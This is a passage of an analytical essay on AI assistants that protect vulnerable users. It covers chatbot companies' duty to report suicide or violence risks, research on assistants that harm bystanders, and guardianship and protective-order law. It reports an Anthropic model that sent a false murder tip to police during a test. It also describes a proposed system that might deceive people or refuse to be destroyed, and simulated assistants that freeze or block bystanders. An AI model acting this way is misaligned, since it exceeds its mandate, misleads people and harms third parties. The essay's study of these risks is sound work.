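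American law already requires some people to break a confidence to prevent a death. The duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) considers the case as a model for AI companies. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The doctors decided that he needed confinement and notified the campus police. The police found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her, and he then killed her.

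Her parents sued, and the California Supreme Court held that when therapists know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to an identifiable person, they must take reasonable care to protect that person. California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists there can meet it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the intended victim and the police. Tarasoff's case suggests that telling only the police may not be enough.

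Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to, and four that have not recognized the duty in any form.

The duty protects other people from the patient. Poddar lost some of his privacy because he threatened a woman who needed the information to protect herself. A suicidal user threatens nobody else and already knows about the danger. Disclosure might save the same person whose confidence the company breaks, so that person's wishes should carry much more weight than Poddar's did. Dwyer draws the same division between the state's protective power and its police power.

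Some of the duty still applies. A company that has seen clear signs of serious danger should respond to them with reasonable care. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to take his own life. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and the company never restricted it. Lior thinks facts like these could support a duty to protect users from themselves, perhaps by warning the authorities or a family member, depending on the user's age and circumstances. Identifying the potential victim is also easier in suicide cases, because it is the account holder. When a user threatens violence, a company often cannot tell who the victim would be.

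Even trained therapists struggle to foresee violence, and a company's reviewers know far less about the people whose messages they read. A chatbot company also holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than a therapist sees, so a broad duty could lead it to search all those conversations. A duty that depends on what the company knows could instead tempt it to stop looking. Lior expects that courts would reject such willful blindness.

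Lior also argues that a duty to disclose would be easier to apply to software than to therapy, because users of a general chatbot have weaker claims to confidentiality. That may be legally correct, but people may confide in a chatbot because they believe nobody else is listening. If they expect it to report them, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot then won't bring up a contact or a crisis line.

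This is a reason to prefer a duty that companies can meet without disclosing anything, for example by helping the user reach a counselor. Lior suggests that even adult users may need to designate an emergency contact, and OpenAI launched Trusted Contact 17 days after the article appeared.

### When a company calls the police

The police are the only recipients in the table not chosen by the user or their family. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy. Soon afterwards, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that alerting the authorities might be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

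A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, drew attention in February 2026 to OpenAI's rules on threats to other people. Nine people died, including the shooter. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025, after its software flagged the account and staff reviewed it, but had not told the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold then required. In the several months before the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that it could refer a case even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It would report the shooter's account if it discovered the account today. After meeting Canadian ministers about the shooting, OpenAI also promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police.

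OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) distinguishes danger to others from danger to the user. OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For users in distress, the document describes crisis resources, alerts to parents and the trusted contact feature that OpenAI was about to introduce. ChatGPT may urge such a user to seek emergency help, but the rules do not commit OpenAI to calling for that help itself.

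Police can also approach the company. OpenAI may release user data to a government agency without the usual legal process if it believes in good faith that a person is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has a similar exception for emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death. The person in danger could be the user. If a user's trusted contact cannot find her and phones the police, officers could ask OpenAI for information about her, even though OpenAI would not have called them itself.

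Two cases in which Anthropic reported a user show how such a referral can unfold, though both concerned alleged threats to others. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that Anthropic's chief executive was his target. The company notified San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning. The man later said he had been joking, and by early September nobody had charged him. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

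Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published the threshold it applied, who makes the decision or how quickly. Brinsa does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet, and a reviewer could not safely have ignored either threat. Speed would be decisive for a suicidal user, because a report that takes from Friday to Tuesday cannot help someone who is in danger on Friday night, and the crisis may have passed by the time officers arrive.

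Both referrals went through human reviewers. An AI agent that can fill in web forms could bypass that review. In July 2026, an Anthropic model running a test on randomly selected websites submitted a false tip to a site that collects tips about unsolved killings. Philadelphia police received it, and US authorities later criticized the company for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Nobody had asked the model to protect anyone, but a protective assistant with a browser would have the same ability. Its mandate should rule out contacting the police unless a person has approved the report.

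A *welfare check* is a police visit to find out whether someone is safe. It can save a person who is unconscious or cannot reach a phone, but it can also bring armed officers to someone who is frightened, ashamed and not expecting them, and who may not follow orders. The officers would know little beyond what the company passed on. Even if the alert was wrong, the user has to explain to the officers, and perhaps to the neighbors, what they typed in private. The user could also be detained, like the children in Polk County whom the authorities hospitalized after school alerts.

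### Silence or the wrong recipient

Sophie Rottenberg, 29, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reported that she had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry, while her parents, her best friend and her human therapist did not know how serious her condition was. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people.

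An alert might have given Rottenberg's family a chance to help. But Trusted Contact didn't exist then, and it would have reached them only if she had named one of them. She was hiding her thoughts from the people she was most likely to name. An alert sent without her consent could have reached someone who loved her, but the same rule would send other users' secrets to a violent husband or to a parent like Amara's father. The company could not reliably tell from a chat which kind of family a user had.

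Failing to alert anyone is also a more visible error than sending a harmful alert. If a user dies after months of conversations, the family can read the record and take it to court. If an alert leads a father to beat his daughter, she may stop using the product and the company may never find out. Companies will therefore tend to correct for silence more than for harmful alerts, even if both do equal damage.

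Death is irreversible, so a fairly low probability of it can justify telling a contact whom an adult user chose for this purpose. The user has agreed to this, and a mistake would probably lead only to an awkward phone call. For a teenager, alerting a linked parent is a reasonable default unless something suggests that the parent is part of the danger. Calling the police requires much stronger evidence and a reason to think that nobody gentler, such as a sister who lives ten minutes away, can reach the person in time.

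An hour-long review is too slow when someone could be harmed within minutes, and OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die by suicide needs a human trained in assessing that risk, and that AI tools do not connect them with one. A chatbot that could bring a crisis counselor into the conversation, with the user's agreement, would offer more than a phone number without telling the family or the police. The counselor could ask whether the user is alone and who would be safe to call. Amara could tell the counselor about her father before anyone contacted him.

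## How help for one person can take control away from others

If Ida's assistant blocks Paul's number, Paul may notice only that his grandmother has stopped answering. He loses something even if the assistant has no goal concerning him. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (first posted in November 2025 as *When Empowerment Disempowers*), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues call this kind of loss *bystander disempowerment* and show how an assistant can cause it just by helping its user well. One of their examples is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the few meeting rooms, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. A short related paper by three of the researchers, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, connects the problem to caregiving, where the aim may be to improve a person's autonomy in general instead of finishing a particular task.

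### Measuring control in bits

Empowerment measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* as a general measure of control for any creature or machine. They wanted one quantity to cover cases as different as the sugar around a bacterium and the money in a person's bank account, since both give more options to whoever has them.

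Suppose Paul steps into an elevator with four buttons and presses one at random. His empowerment is the *mutual information* between his action *A* and the resulting state *S*, here the floor where he gets out:

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*).

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about his floor before anyone knows which button he pressed, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they know. Both are measured in bits. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit of uncertainty, and four give two.

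| How the elevator behaves | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Paul's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each button leads to its own floor | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Two buttons lead to the first floor and two to the second | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The elevator ignores the buttons and picks one of four floors at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

With the broken buttons in the last row, Paul still visits every floor as often as he would if they worked, but his choice makes no difference.

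Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment as the most mutual information a person could achieve by choosing actions freely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that if every action has one certain result, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can reach. Yang and colleagues calculate mutual information from how people actually behave, so their value can be lower. Both versions give the same numbers in the elevator example.

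An assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment tries to leave them able to do many things and lets them choose. Much of its appeal is that it does not have to guess what the person wants.

### When help becomes disempowerment

Paul's empowerment could be low for reasons that have nothing to do with an assistant, so Yang and colleagues measure a difference. They add up the bystander's empowerment over time, giving later moments somewhat less weight, and write the total as *J*. They calculate it once with the trained assistant and once with a *reference assistant*, for instance one that acts at random, in the same setting and with the same people. Bystander disempowerment is the gap:

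*D* = *J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant).

If Paul has 2 bits at each of ten steps with the reference assistant and 1.5 bits with the trained one, *D* is 5 bits, ignoring the discount for later steps. Any positive *D* counts as disempowerment.

They then prove a theorem about how this comes about. A *trade-off action* is one that raises the user's present and future empowerment compared with the reference assistant while lowering the bystander's by at least δ. The bystander is worse off overall whenever

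η × δ > ε.

The extra weight of trade-off actions, η, is how much more often the trained assistant chooses them than the reference assistant does, added up over the situations the trained assistant gets into. The last term, ε, is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does. Suppose the assistant takes ten extra trade-off actions and Paul loses at least half a bit from each, or at least 5 bits in total. If its other actions could bring him no more than 3 bits, his net loss is at least 2 bits. If they could bring him 6, the theorem doesn't show whether he loses overall.

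This result is close to trivial, since it shows only that someone whose losses exceed their gains has lost overall. The inequality also leaves out the size of the user's gain, so an assistant that barely helps Ida can satisfy it as easily as one that rescues her. The useful part is that η and δ multiply. Two hundred actions that each take a twentieth of a bit from Paul take 10 bits in total, twice as much as the ten larger ones. A rule that forbids only large intrusions on bystanders would allow all two hundred.

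Yang and colleagues identify bottlenecks that the assistant controls as one source of such actions. In their example, the bottleneck is a narrow hallway. Ida's phone is also a bottleneck, because nearly everyone who wants to reach her from a distance has to go through it.

### What the assistants did

The theorem doesn't predict how often a real assistant would choose trade-off actions, so Yang and colleagues trained assistants in simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. Each world is a small grid with walls, movable boxes and three players: a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk toward goal squares, score a point on arrival and then get a new goal. Neither gains anything when the other fails. The assistant helps the user, mostly by clearing boxes out of the way.

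The researchers tested 400 computer-generated layouts with assistants at four levels of capability. A limited assistant had to stand next to a box to move it. A stronger one could move any box from a distance, and the strongest could also freeze the bystander in place. The two training objectives were to maximize the user's empowerment and to make the user as likely as possible to reach their goal (*goal inference*).

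The bystander lost some empowerment in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant, but these percentages do not show how large the losses were. The generator started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The figures therefore describe worlds where one person needs help and the other is doing fine, which is a reasonable model of Ida and Paul but not of shared spaces in general.

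The assistant that could freeze the bystander had both the highest and the lowest rates of disempowerment. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts with goal inference and in 27% with empowerment maximization. Its abilities were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the objective. Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment does not steadily increase with capability, and that a more capable assistant with the right objective might help its user while doing less harm to others.

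The gap probably comes from what each objective rewards. An assistant steering the user to one square earns more when the user gets there sooner, and freezing anyone who might step into the path is a quick way to keep them from blocking it. An assistant rewarded for putting many squares within the user's reach may gain more by moving boxes than by freezing one person.

A protective assistant usually has the first kind of objective, which specifies one outcome, such as "Stop Ida from losing $3,000 tonight." Blocking Paul's number is the equivalent of the freeze. A designer could remove this crudest option by giving the assistant no power to act directly on other people, but assistants that could only move boxes also disempowered bystanders.

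The 27% is still more than one layout in four, and it does not show that the empowerment objective is safe. In a hand-built layout from the earlier version of the work, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. When trained only to increase the user's empowerment, it learned to freeze the bystander more and more often.

Another hand-built layout shows that an assistant can harm a bystander without benefiting the user. The assistant pushed a box sideways to let the user out of a corner, which shut the bystander in a hallway, and it never pulled the box back. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside and left the box alone. Limiting an assistant's abilities can also make it less helpful without protecting bystanders. In a variant where the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, it helped the user less and disempowered the bystander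 about as much.

Empowerment has another drawback as a goal for Ida's own assistant. Salge and colleagues warn that a system maximizing empowerment will not seek a result that someone wants if that result leaves few options open. A gift is one such result, since Ida can do less next month if she sends Paul $3,000 than if she keeps it. An assistant that looks far enough ahead therefore has a reason to discourage every generous thing she does.

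### Why older safeguards miss the bystander

Researchers had been working on unwanted side effects for years before this. A robot crossing a room should walk around a vase, even if nobody remembered to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when its actions put possible future states out of reach. For each state *s*, let *R*(*s*) be how easily the agent can get there now, and *R*₀(*s*) how easily it could have from a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. The penalty is proportional to

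the average over all *s* of max(*R*₀(*s*) − *R*(*s*), 0).

Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it costs more.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal to people nearby. In one test world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the world's starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, and the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it. An assistant that tried to keep Ida's savings as it found them would likewise try to stop her from spending them. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized only for changes it causes.

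*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't have to pursue, and penalize it for changing how well it could pursue them. For an action *a*, the penalty is

the sum over the extra goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(do nothing)|,

where *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could do at goal *i* from then on. Gains in ability count as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to dodge being switched off. The extra goals can be random, and in one test five of them were enough to prevent the side effect.

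Both measures depend on what the agent can still do. If an assistant holds the master key to Paul's elevator, it can send the elevator to any floor whether it obeys his buttons or ignores them. Ignoring them reduces his empowerment from 2 bits to zero, but neither penalty needs to rise. The same problem arises if the assistant blocks his number. Because the assistant can unblock it at any time, its own measure treats the step as almost perfectly reversible, even though Paul can't reverse it.

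Turner and colleagues wanted designers to be able to correct an agent with the wrong objective before it did lasting damage, and for that purpose the agent's own abilities are the right thing to protect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes this approach easier to control by adjusting the strength of the penalty as the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates the limit. It also lets the designer choose what the penalty measures, so the guarantee covers Paul only if the designer includes him in that measure.

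### Counting the bystander

The obvious remedy is to count other people's welfare directly. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) adds other people's expected future welfare to the agent's reward, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that can differ from person to person. One variant compares each person's prospects with what they were at the start and counts only the losses. Under that variant, Ida's assistant would gain no reward for helping Paul but would lose reward for making him worse off. This seems about right for a bystander. But the losses are added to the rest of the reward, so the agent might still harm people and do just enough good to make up for it, as the paper notes.

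Yang and colleagues took a simpler approach and trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested 110 versions of one layout, varying the positions of the goal and of a key that the players needed to score. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest.

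Under the joint objective, the user scored significantly less than with an assistant that served only them, while the bystander scored more. In the layouts where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended up only about 2% higher than with an assistant acting at random, so the joint objective seems mainly to have prevented the harm to the bystander.

Ida's assistant exists because she may need protecting. If it valued Paul's options exactly as much as hers, it could allow a small loss to her for the sake of a slightly larger gain to him, which is a serious objection to weighing them equally. The hallway example suggests a rule under which Ida gives up nothing. Among the steps that protect her equally well, the assistant should take the one that reduces other people's options least. Under this rule, the bystander in the hallway would have stayed free to move. The rule doesn't help when the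 steps that protect her best also reduce Paul's options most, and somebody then has to decide how much of his loss her safety is worth.

A plain sum is also indifferent to who ends up with the control. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an aggregate that gives more weight to people who have little. They measure each person's power *I*, also in bits, by how many different goals the person could attain and how reliably. They then combine the scores as

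*P* = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*)),

where a larger ξ means a stronger dislike of inequality.

If ξ is 1 and Ida and Paul have 2 bits each, the sum is 4 and *P* is 1. If the assistant then raises Ida to 5 bits and cuts Paul to 1, the sum rises to 6, so the change is an improvement under the joint objective, but it is a loss under *P*, which falls to about 0.91. While Paul has only 1 bit, no increase for Ida can raise *P* above 1.

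Heitzig and Potham also derive some behavior that would suit a protective assistant. Their system asks for confirmation of an order that might be a mistake, but it eventually obeys. In one calculation, where the person errs 10% of the time, the best policy is to wait for two matching instructions before acting. They acknowledge that the system might also give people false beliefs about one another if that left everyone better able to reach their goals, and that it might refuse to let anyone destroy it. An assistant that told Ida a comforting lie about Paul would be hard to defend even if they both ended up with more options.

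### From the grid to Ida's family

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) takes empowerment beyond grids, using it as a training objective for language models that help people write code. The assistant fills in the predictable parts and leaves the person the decisions that shape the program. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants built around one user, lists three ways such a system can involve someone who never operates it. It may hold information about them, sense them in a shared space, or expose them to its outputs and actions, and Ida's assistant could do all three to Paul.

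The percentages should not be applied to her household, however, because the experiments measure a very narrow kind of control. To estimate a player's empowerment, the software varies that player's first move, lets everyone move at random after that, and checks which square the player is on after three steps. Nothing on the board represents a person's standing with the police or with their own family. If an assistant falsely reported Paul for fraud, a measure like this would show no loss of control until an officer physically stopped him.

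The simulated user and bystander also follow fixed path-planning rules and never learn, so the bystander doesn't work out that the assistant is the problem. Paul could call from a friend's phone or drive over, which would make the block less harmful than it is in the model. He might instead conclude that his grandmother wants nothing more to do with him and stop trying. Removing the block would not then restore what he had lost.

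A reference assistant that acts at random is a convenient baseline in a grid, but it may also get in people's way, so *D* can understate how much a person loses. Suppose Paul would have 2 bits with no assistant, 1 bit with a random one and half a bit with the trained one. *D* is then half a bit, although Paul has one and a half bits less than he would with no assistant. The definition allows any reference, so a designer testing a protective system should use two. Comparing the system with no assistant shows how much Paul loses because Ida has an assistant. Comparing it with a milder step, such as a warning, shows how much he loses because the assistant went further than that.

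The largest gap is moral, because *D* is the same for blocking an honest grandson and blocking a thief who has taken over his number if both remove the same number of bits. Heitzig and Potham require their aggregate to depend only on how much power people have, not on who they are, and to rise when power moves from someone with more to someone with less. By itself, the second requirement would favor a destitute stranger's theft from comfortable Ida if the money gave him the options she lost. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, presumably including a norm against stealing, but they offer this as a hypothesis without a formal analysis. Giving a thief a caring coefficient of zero could mark the difference, but the assistant would first have to know who the thief is, and counting options cannot determine whether someone's conduct justifies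 restricting them.

Counting Paul's loss can correct the estimated cost of a mistaken hold. The 18% threshold for holding Ida's payment weighed a benefit of 23 against a cost of 5 to her alone. If a mistaken hold also makes Paul miss his rent, and someone estimates his loss at 7, the cost rises to 12 and the threshold to 12/35, or 34%. At a 25% probability that a hold is warranted, the assistant would hold the payment only if it left out Paul's loss.

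## Acting against a person suspected of harming the user

Raising the threshold from 18% to 34% gives Paul's loss some weight when the assistant decides whether to hold Ida's payment, but a large enough benefit to Ida could still outweigh it. That is acceptable for a payment hold, because the money is Ida's, but not for every step. If Ida can't pay her electricity bill and Paul has $500 in his account, her need does not entitle an assistant to send his money to the power company. Ida's need can justify protecting her, but restricting someone else also requires a reason that concerns that person, such as evidence that they threaten her or have wronged her.

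### A relative who only upsets her

Helen's case is a useful test of this principle because she has done nothing wrong. Suppose she phones most evenings to argue that her mother, Ida, should move into a care home. Ida sleeps badly after the calls and forgets her pills the next morning. The assistant can see the pattern, and it could probably help Ida sleep better by blocking Helen's calls.

If Ida asks the assistant to silence the calls, her request is reason enough, since Helen has no right to an answer. If the assistant blocks Helen unasked, it takes over a decision about Ida's family and cuts Helen off for having an opinion about care homes, which may even be correct. The assistant could remind Ida about the pills and suggest that she take Helen's calls in the morning, which would meet the need without restricting anyone.

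The case is harder if Ida has advanced dementia, cannot decide whom to speak to, and panics for hours after each call from Helen. A short limit on the calls then seems defensible even though Helen is innocent, because the calls endanger Ida. A family might keep a grandson with flu away from a frail patient for the same kind of reason. Such a danger can justify limiting contact, but not warning the bank about Helen or reporting her to an agency, because those steps accuse her of something she has not done.

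### When a guardian may restrict contact

Guardians such as April Parks isolated people by controlling who could see them, and several states now limit that power by statute. Under the uniform guardianship act, a guardian generally may not restrict an adult's visits, calls, mail or social media. The Maine Legislature's *Special limitations on guardian's power* lets a guardian restrict contact with someone if a court has specifically authorized it, a protective order already limits contact with that person, or the guardian has good cause to believe that interaction with that person poses a risk of significant physical, psychological or financial harm to the adult.

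New Mexico added a similar rule in July 2018 (New Mexico Statutes, *General powers and duties of the limited guardian and guardian*, 2018). Virginia's rule protects people who have an established relationship with the adult (FindLaw). The table compares what each state requires when a guardian acts without first going to court.

| State | What the guardian needs | Time limit | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
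| Maine | Good cause to believe that contact with the person risks significant harm | None stated | The adult immediately, and others entitled to notice within seven days |
| New Mexico | Good cause to believe the same about a "specified person" | Seven business days for family and friends, 60 days for anyone else | None stated in the contact rule |
| Virginia | A reasonable restriction to prevent harm or financial exploitation, after considering the adult's expressed wishes | None stated | The restricted person, the court, social services and usually the adult |

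None of these rules requires the guardian to show wrongdoing, so a guardian could restrict Helen's calls if they caused Ida significant psychological harm. The word "significant" in the Maine and New Mexico rules should exclude an ordinary bad night. The reference to a specified person prevents a guardian from turning away every visitor when only one is stealing.

New Mexico's shorter limit for family and friends makes sense, even though relatives are often the ones who exploit older people. Losing a daughter's visits usually hurts an adult more than losing a stranger's, so the guardian should have less time before a judge has to approve the restriction. Seven business days can still include a birthday or the last week of a friend's life. The statute also does not say whether a guardian may impose a second restriction when the first one expires. A guardian would have to remember to do this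 each time, but software could renew a restriction automatically and indefinitely.

Virginia's rule has no fixed limit, but it gives guardians more ways to avoid a complete ban. They can limit the time, length, place or method of contact, or have someone supervise it, and they must choose the least restrictive means that prevents the harm. For Helen, that might mean one call each morning. Virginia DARS's *Virginia Guardian Training*, from the state's aging and rehabilitation agency, tells guardians to explain the restriction and the reason for it on an official form, and to give a copy to the restricted person. The form also includes instructions for challenging the decision. If the judge finds that the guardian acted in bad faith, the guardian may have to pay the other side's legal costs personally, and someone who brings a frivolous challenge may have to pay the guardian's.

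Notice is less certain in Maine. According to a chart of visiting rules compiled by the law graduate Evangeline Stewart, the adult's spouse, domestic partner and adult children may object there, but not a grandson like Paul. The chart also shows that around 2021 the guardian decided about visits in Maryland and West Virginia, while Rhode Island required a court order before any restriction and allowed sanctions against a guardian who deliberately isolated someone.

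### When the user wants the contact

A restriction on one person can also go against the wishes of the person it protects. Margaret Banks, who lived in a care facility in Minnesota, was in an on-and-off relationship with Richard Gellerman for about ten years. Her daughter and guardian, Tammy Harris, asked a court for a harassment restraining order against him. Harris said that the relationship involved drugs and alcohol, that Gellerman had made her mother suicidal, and that the stress made her mother grind her teeth, according to WealthCounsel's *Can a Guardian Obtain a Restraining Order Over Ward's Objections?*.

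Banks hired a lawyer, who filed her sworn statement that she wanted to see Gellerman. But the lawyer withdrew before the hearing, and Banks did not testify. Harris told the judge that her mother did not want to see Gellerman, and the judge kept the order in place. *Person Under Guardianship May Retain Right to Visitation*, an article from an Arizona law firm, reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed this decision in January 2021. The trial judge had not considered Banks's wishes or her rights under the state's bill of rights for people under guardianship, which protects contact with others unless it poses a risk of significant harm.

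The appeals court sent Banks's part of the case back to be reconsidered (Lexis Legal News, 2021), so it did not rule that Gellerman was safe. His visits might have been as harmful as Harris said. The mistake was to let the person asking for the restriction also report what Banks wanted, when Banks had said the opposite in writing. An assistant could make this mistake by inferring from Ida's short replies that she would rather not hear from Paul. It can ask her instead, and anyone reviewing the decision should hear her answer in her own words.

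The trial judge had also barred Gellerman from contacting Harris herself. The appeals court reversed that order because the evidence consisted of a single phone call, and the law required repeated contacts. The daughter's worry about her mother could not make up for the lack of evidence about what Gellerman had done to the daughter.

### Orders that bind the other person

Guardians restrict contact through their power over the protected adult. A court can instead issue an order against the person causing the danger and leave the adult's rights intact. Under the uniform act, a judge normally has to find that an adult meets the incapacity standard before making a protective arrangement, with an exception for financial exploitation.

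The Washington State Legislature's *Basis for protective arrangement instead of conservatorship for adult or minor* lets a court restrict a specified person's access to an adult or the adult's property, whether or not the adult is incapable. The court must find clear and convincing evidence that the person used fraud, coercion, duress, or deception and control to cause, or try to cause, something that would have harmed the adult financially. It must also find, by the same standard, that the person poses a serious risk of substantial financial harm.

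Maine requires only one of these. The Maine Legislature's *Basis for protective arrangements instead of conservatorship for adult or minor* lets a judge restrict a person who has used fraud or coercion to cause or attempt harm, *or* who poses a significant risk of harm. The second ground could apply to someone who has never done anything wrong. Washington's version is the better model for an AI system. An AI system is likely to be worse than a judge at predicting what a relative will do next, so its accusations should at least start from something that has happened.

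Under the Washington State Legislature's *Basis for protective arrangement instead of guardianship for adult*, a judge could keep Paul away from Ida's account if he had tricked her into paying him, while she went on spending her own money. His two earlier requests would not be enough, since Ida may have chosen to help him. The judge would not have to find that Ida cannot meet her essential needs, but this exception covers only financial harm. A judge must make that finding before restricting someone who endangers an adult physically or psychologically.

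Courts have little experience with these orders. In *Other Protective Arrangements*, Menashe (2022) described the law as largely untested, since only Maine and Washington had adopted the uniform act by then. Kohn and English found that courts used protective orders instead of guardianship only sporadically. The statutes therefore set out carefully what should have to be proved to a judge, but they don't yet provide evidence that these orders keep people safer than guardianship does.

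### Capable adults under pressure in England

English judges have longer experience of protecting adults who have the mental capacity to make their own decisions but may not be free to do so. The High Court's *A Local Authority v MA & Ors* (2005), which lawyers call *Re SA*, concerned SA, a profoundly deaf woman about to turn 18. She communicated in British Sign Language, which neither of her parents could use. She understood what marriage was and wanted her parents to find her a husband, but she also wanted to keep living in her home town in England. Social workers feared that her family would take her to Pakistan to marry someone without her real agreement. A psychologist found that she could not understand that immigration rules might keep her husband out of the UK.

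Mr Justice Munby responded to this difficulty by restricting her parents rather than deciding for her. They could not take her abroad or arrange a marriage unless she had consented in writing, after someone explained the plan in sign language and a notary confirmed that she understood it. A bridegroom also had to promise to live in her home town and to let a British official interview her alone. Her parents could not stop her from speaking privately with her lawyer.

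SA's informed consent would lift the main restrictions on her parents, so the order gave her more control over her marriage. It also limited her slightly, because her lawyer kept her passport until she gave the same kind of consent to receive it. The judge set no end date and expected the order to last until she married, but she could ask the court to change or end it at any time. Police could arrest her parents without a new court order only for using violence against her, and that power expired after about six months. The judge had not found that her parents had already forced her into anything, but the danger was specific enough to justify asking them to obtain her consent, which honest parents could do without much hardship.

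The High Court's *A Local Authority v DL & Ors* (2011) later tested the same power against an adult son. DL was in his fifties and lived with his parents, who were 85 and 90. The local authority alleged that he hit and threatened them, controlled which rooms they used and who could visit, and pressed his father to sign over the house. A judge had issued temporary orders against all of this without first hearing from DL. The orders also barred him from "punishing" his parents, for example by making his father write lines.

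DL argued that the Mental Capacity Act had replaced the court's older power, and that adults with capacity may choose to live in a bad situation. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2012. 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* (2012) explains that the judges held that protecting people from coercion can restore their freedom to decide. Any order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judges approved an approach that is "facilitative, rather than dictatorial". One judge added that adults are entitled to be obstinate and irrational, so an unwise decision does not by itself justify intervention.

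The ruling established that judges have this power, but not that DL had abused anyone, because both courts worked from assumed facts, most of which he denied. His mother did not want proceedings against him, and neither parent supported the orders. A social work expert concluded that DL's influence had compromised both parents' ability to decide, but recorded that his father had resisted some of the pressure and that his mother could still give instructions reflecting her own wishes. The expert had not interviewed DL, having been unable to rearrange the appointment to suit him.

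If Ida says she wants to see Paul, an assistant can't easily tell whether she is frightened of him or fond of him. Treating her loyalty as evidence of coercion would leave her no way to defend him. It would be better to make sure she can speak to someone alone, as *Re SA* suggests. The assistant could offer her a private call with a friend she has chosen while Paul is out of the house. Offering the call would help her if she were afraid and would not itself restrict anyone.

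English courts have also restricted the dangerous person while letting the relationship continue. A woman known as FH had been married for about 60 years to a man who abused her verbally and, according to social workers, coerced her. Both said they loved each other. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The inherent jurisdiction* reports that in 2024 a judge barred him from removing her from her care home or seeing her without a third party present. A supervisor would sit within sight, at or just outside the door. The husband could ask the court to change the order.

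The court had been harder on FH herself in 2021, when it authorized the local authority to move her to a care home, using modest restraint if necessary. In a 2019 case described in Mills & Reeve's *Use of an injunction to protect a vulnerable adult*, a local authority had obtained an order forbidding a 32-year-old woman to live with her parents, whom it suspected of influencing her. The judge approved of temporary protection but found that order inappropriate. Before seeking an order against a vulnerable person, an authority has to consider whether she would hear about it, understand its purpose and appreciate what would happen if she broke it. The same objection applies to an assistant that silently stops Ida from calling Paul, since she would not know there was a restriction to challenge.

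The main weakness of the English power is that nobody has written down its limits. Ireland's Law Reform Commission, quoted by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, values the power's flexibility but argues that intrusive powers need clear thresholds in legislation. Software's mandate needs more precise limits than the High Court has, because a judge still has to hear arguments and give reasons, which software does only if someone designs it to.

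### Google's accusation of two fathers

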